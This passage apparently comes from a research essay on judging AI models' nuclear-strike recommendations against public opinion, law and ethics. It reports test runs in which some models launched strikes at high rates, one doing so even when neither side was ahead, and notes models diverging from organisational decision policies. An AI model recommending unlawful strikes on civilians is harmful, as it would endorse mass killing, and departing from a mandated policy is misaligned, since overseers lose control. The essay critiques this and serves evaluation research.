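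Real models show the same problem. In Touchent's English runs, when a model was losing badly and a strike was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 launched 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 launched every time. Anyone who tested only that scenario would call them similar. But when neither side was ahead, Opus never launched, while GPT-5.2 still launched every time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which tested whether models follow organisations' decision policies, reports a related result. In one domain, models that reached similarly accurate decisions differed greatly in how well their process matched the policy. Changing the scenario is the simplest way to expose such differences.

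Even when a model is compared with only one public, the result can depend on the survey question. YouGov found that 6% of Britons think it would be acceptable for a country to use nuclear weapons first, and 84% think it would not. Yet about half would support a nuclear strike on terrorists if it worked better than a conventional one. A model that chose such a strike 30% of the time would look five times as willing as the British by the first measure, but less willing by the second.

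Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025, and 81% said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from other weapons and that using them is always wrong. In the 24-country survey, at least 62% of Italians approved of American nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on an ally. Unless opinion changed a great deal between the two surveys, at least 43% of Italians must hold both views.

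I think polls show which rule people endorse, while experiments show when they would make an exception. Researchers comparing a model with the public should decide which of these to measure. Battistelli and Farruggia think instead that polls capture a detached, "rational" opinion and experiments capture an emotional attitude, but I don't think the evidence supports so neat a division. A person who compares a 45% chance with a 90% chance is calculating more than one who rules out nuclear weapons whatever the circumstances. And Dill and her colleagues, replying to critics, say their respondents may not have been emotional enough, since a real attack would arouse far stronger feelings.

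### Why a popular strike can still be wrong

A model that matched the American public on every version of the Iran scenario would recommend destroying a city more than half the time, and an American survey leaves out the views of the 100,000 people who would die there.

Public opinion of the same act can also change over time. On one version of the question, American support for the bombing of Hiroshima fell from 85% in 1945 to 45% in 2015. If majority approval made the bombing right, the same bombing would have been right in 1945 and wrong by 2015.

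Some of the support seems to depend on errors of judgement. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* draws on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and attributes part of their support to psychological biases. These include the affect heuristic (judging an option by how it feels) and psychic numbing (feeling less for each victim as the number of victims grows). A model trained to match the public could acquire the same errors.

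Some of the shifts in these experiments are reasonable, though. Some people who are appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may still support it when the alternative is an attack that would kill millions. The researchers treat this as an effect of comparison, but preferring thousands of deaths to millions can be sound reasoning. Public opinion mixes bias with reasonable judgement, and the percentages don't separate the two.

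The best argument for using a public as the standard is the democratic one that if citizens don't decide what a model may recommend, a company or a ministry will, and neither has a better claim to moral authority than they do. But democracies already limit what a majority may do in war. Public approval is no defense for a soldier who shoots prisoners, for example. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, responds to high public support for nuclear strikes by calling for more checks. Before an American president could order a nuclear first strike, the vice president would have to agree and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal.

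A model's recommendations could be judged by the same legal test. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on noncombatants, and it forbids attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The first rule makes it illegal to destroy the Iranian city to force a surrender, whatever the weapon, so the acceptable rate of recommending it is zero. A model that recommended the strike in 20% of runs would be well below the 56% of Americans who preferred it, but it would still be recommending a war crime in those runs.

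The Libyan laboratory is a harder case because it is a military target, and lawyers could disagree about whether 2,700 casualties would be excessive. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. Countries have also accepted different obligations. Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa have ratified the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has.

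Ethical theories disagree about the laboratory too. Treat every casualty as a death and suppose that destroying the laboratory would certainly prevent the attack. The expected results are:

| Strike | Compatriots saved | Foreigners killed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Conventional | 0.45 × 3,000 = 1,350 | 2,700 |

Someone who values all lives equally would see no gain from the nuclear strike and a large loss from the conventional one, even before considering fallout or the precedent. Someone who puts compatriots first would accept the nuclear strike. Someone who holds the nuclear taboo would reject it regardless of the numbers.

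In hard cases, choosing among these theories brings back the problem of choosing among publics, but not every case is hard. Four in five Americans agree that deliberately attacking civilians is wrong, even if many abandon that principle when the lives of 20,000 soldiers are at stake. A rule against destroying cities therefore holds a model to a principle that most Americans already accept.

So I would judge a model's conduct by a legal or ethical standard stated in advance. Human answers still matter for deciding whether a model should replace officials. If the officials order unlawful strikes more often than the model does, using the model might save lives. That could be a reason to prefer it, but it would not make the model's own unlawful strikes any more acceptable.

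### What a study should report

Any study that compares a model with people on nuclear strikes should tell its readers:

- **The purpose.** "We want to know whether this model would change the advice British ministers receive" leads to a different design from "we want to know whether its advice is acceptable". If the purpose is to judge conduct, the study should state the rule it applies and which cases the rule leaves unclear.
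- **The publics, and why the researchers chose them.** "Americans, because the best data are American" is an honest reason. The study should also give the dates of the surveys and mention any large group that they left out.
- **The exact scenario and question.** People and models should read the same text and choose from the same options. Small additions can matter enormously for a model. An instruction to write all its analysis in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%.
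- **Levels and treatment effects.** At least one important detail, such as the civilian death toll, should vary for both people and models. The study should give the support in each version as well as the change between them, with margins of error.
- **Whether the verdict changes with the baseline.** A good summary of an invented result might read: "The model chose the strike in 45% of runs. It was more willing than 12 of the 20 publics we surveyed, including the British, and less willing than the other eight. Unlike all 20, it was no less willing when more civilians would die."
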